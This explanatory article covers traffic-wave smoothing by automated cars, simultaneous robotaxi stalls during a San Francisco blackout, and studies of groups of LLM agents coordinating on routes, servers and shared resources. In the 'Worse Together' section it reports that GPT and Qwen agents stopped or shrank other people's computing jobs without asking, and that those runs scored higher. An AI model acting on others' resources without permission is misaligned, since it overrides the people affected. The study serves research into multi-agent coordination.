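Suppose the car in front travels at 9 metres a second for 5 seconds and then at 5 metres a second for another 5 seconds. A car following at a steady 7 metres a second falls 10 metres further behind and then makes up those 10 metres. It covers the same distance in the same time without braking, so the driver behind has no reason to brake either.

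The table compares all the cars on the track during the wave with the best period after the steady car took over.

| What controlled the steady car | Fuel use | Hard braking | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, at a speed chosen by an observer | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| A trained person, at a speed chosen by an observer | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| Software that worked out the speed itself | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

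In the first run, the wave returned when the observer raised the target speed from 7.5 to 8 metres a second, because the steady car then kept catching up with the one in front and having to slow down. It returned again after the software handed back control.

There was only one run of each kind, and comparing the best stretch with the wave at its worst makes the savings look large. In the first run, fuel use averaged 24.6 litres per 100 kilometres during the original wave and 17.4 after the software handed back control. Measured against that later period, the saving would be 19% instead of 42.5%, which is still a lot for changing one car in 21. The second row also shows that a person can achieve much of this benefit without automation, so it comes mainly from how the car is driven.

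This is harder on a motorway, because drivers can change lanes and fill the gap that the steady car needs. In November 2022, the CIRCLES Consortium, a group of universities and other partners, put 100 specially equipped cars into traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The cars were Nissan Rogues, and 300 high-resolution sensors lined the road, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) calls it the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway.

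Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report what happened around one additional type of controller, which ran on a single car in one of the four lanes during a morning rush hour. The software calculated three accelerations and used the lowest:

- one that would let the car stop safely even if the car in front braked as hard as it could;
- one that would bring it to the target speed;
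- one that responded to the car in front as gently as possible.

Over the 1.4 kilometres behind this car, the variance in speed was half what it was in front. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and the waves began to return at about 600. If cars are 20 metres apart, one steady car every 600 metres would be one in 30, or about 3% of the cars in each lane.

That is promising, but it comes from one car on one morning, and traffic behind it might have been smoother anyway. Speed variance also isn't a measure of fuel use. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports simulated fuel savings of more than 15% where the waves were strongest, with 4% of vehicles automated. However, the simulation had only one lane, so nobody could cut into the gap.

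A robotaxi won't necessarily drive this way just because it is automated. If its designers reward it only for getting its own passenger there quickly and safely, the reward doesn't encourage it to smooth the traffic behind it. Smoothing a wave doesn't necessarily delay the passenger, but other ways of helping traffic do. LIRA Lab, a robotics research group, studies fleets that would take slower routes to relieve congestion on the faster ones. Passengers might reasonably object unless they had agreed to this or got a cheaper ride.

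### When the whole fleet does the same thing

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at many of the dark junctions. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for confirmation to a remote assistant. The company said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

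Cars that ask human assistants for help can face long waits when many are confused at once, even though asking is sensible when only one is. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 questions a minute and usually get 10. If a power cut raises the number they get to 40, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait another 30 minutes. Human drivers also get confused when traffic lights go out, but they don't all depend on the same small group of people for instructions.

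Average failure rates can hide the risk of many cars failing at once. If each of 1,000 cars independently gets stuck one day in 100, about ten will be stuck somewhere in the city each day, and traffic can flow around them. If a shared fault instead stops all 1,000 on one day in 100, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 block the streets on the same day. Developers therefore have to test what happens when every car meets the same problem at once. Han and colleagues point out that mathematical models of mixed groups usually treat the artificial agents as independent, although one company may own many of them.

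Similar agents can also get in each other's way without any fault. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly choose between two identical roads. Each road took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, in proportion to the share of travellers using it, so an even split meant 60 minutes for everyone.

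When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the agents' average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many other drivers would see the same message and might crowd that road. Nearly all the agents avoided the named road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching, but hardly any did, even after 100 rounds.

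People given the same warning spread themselves out. Some nearly always took the recommended road and others nearly always avoided it, so the two groups roughly balanced. Ezaki and colleagues also mixed people and agents in groups of 20, all with the warning:

| AI agents in the group | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 min | – | 62 min |
| 5 | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
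| 10 | 57 min | 67 min | 62 min |
| 15 | 44 min | 80 min | 71 min |
| 20 | – | 96 min | 96 min |

With ten agents, the overall average trip time looks as good as it does for people alone, but the agents' trips take ten minutes longer than the people's. The people had learned to use the road that the agents avoided. If each agent were choosing a route for a passenger, the passengers would lose that time.

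The severity of this problem depends on the model. The warning added only three to five minutes for versions of Claude and Gemini, and letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before it answered brought the average down to 70–75 minutes. But newer models don't necessarily avoid the problem, since agents running GPT-6 Luna at its default setting crowded onto one road even without the warning. The prompt also told every agent to think about how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess each other.

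One remedy is to give the agents different information. Warning only 5 of 20 agents, and giving the rest just travel times, brought the average down to 65 minutes. The same researchers tested another version of this remedy in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Nine agents each had a job to submit to one of two servers, the first with room for six jobs and the second for two. Once agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 had been told how the first server could recover, and saw that it was working again, all nine chose it. The second server went unused, so six jobs got done instead of eight. With GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving each agent a different number spread the jobs across the servers, and more of them got done, although nobody had told the agents what the numbers were for.

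### A separate agent for each person

A company can coordinate its own robotaxis from one control centre, but personal AI agents that book appointments or share a budget for different people often have no central coordinator. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios. Either a single agent served everybody, or each person had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The people's requests competed for something limited but left room for a sensible compromise.

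The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings were:

| What people shared | Measure of success | One agent for all | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code to a project | Value of code added in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

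In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one person had a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent met the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The separate agents failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many of them never acted, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as the group grew from 4 agents to 16. No agent took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, and those runs usually scored higher, so a group can score well even when its agents behave in ways that the people affected would resent.

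In the group bookings, the problem was mostly timing. The agent placing the order had almost always been sent the special request, but it had read the request before ordering only 47–67% of the time. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 45% when the researchers reran them without this change. But more communication doesn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages, since they could still share notes on patients.

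The study doesn't show that separate agents are bound to do worse than a single agent. With clearer instructions about urgent bookings, the separate clinic agents reached 95%, ahead of the single agent's 84%, though the single agent doesn't appear to have received the same instructions. The researchers decided how much each job was worth, and the single agent could see every request, which gave it an advantage. Real users may not want one agent to know so much about them, or may not trust it to be fair. AI judges decided whether agents had asked permission, and the researchers didn't check those judgements against human ones.

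Traffic usually can't have a single agent coordinating everyone either. A traffic light comes closest, but most encounters happen without one. A shared order of priority may work instead. In the code queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader as with one when the researchers told all of them the order. A give-way rule sets such an order for drivers at a junction.
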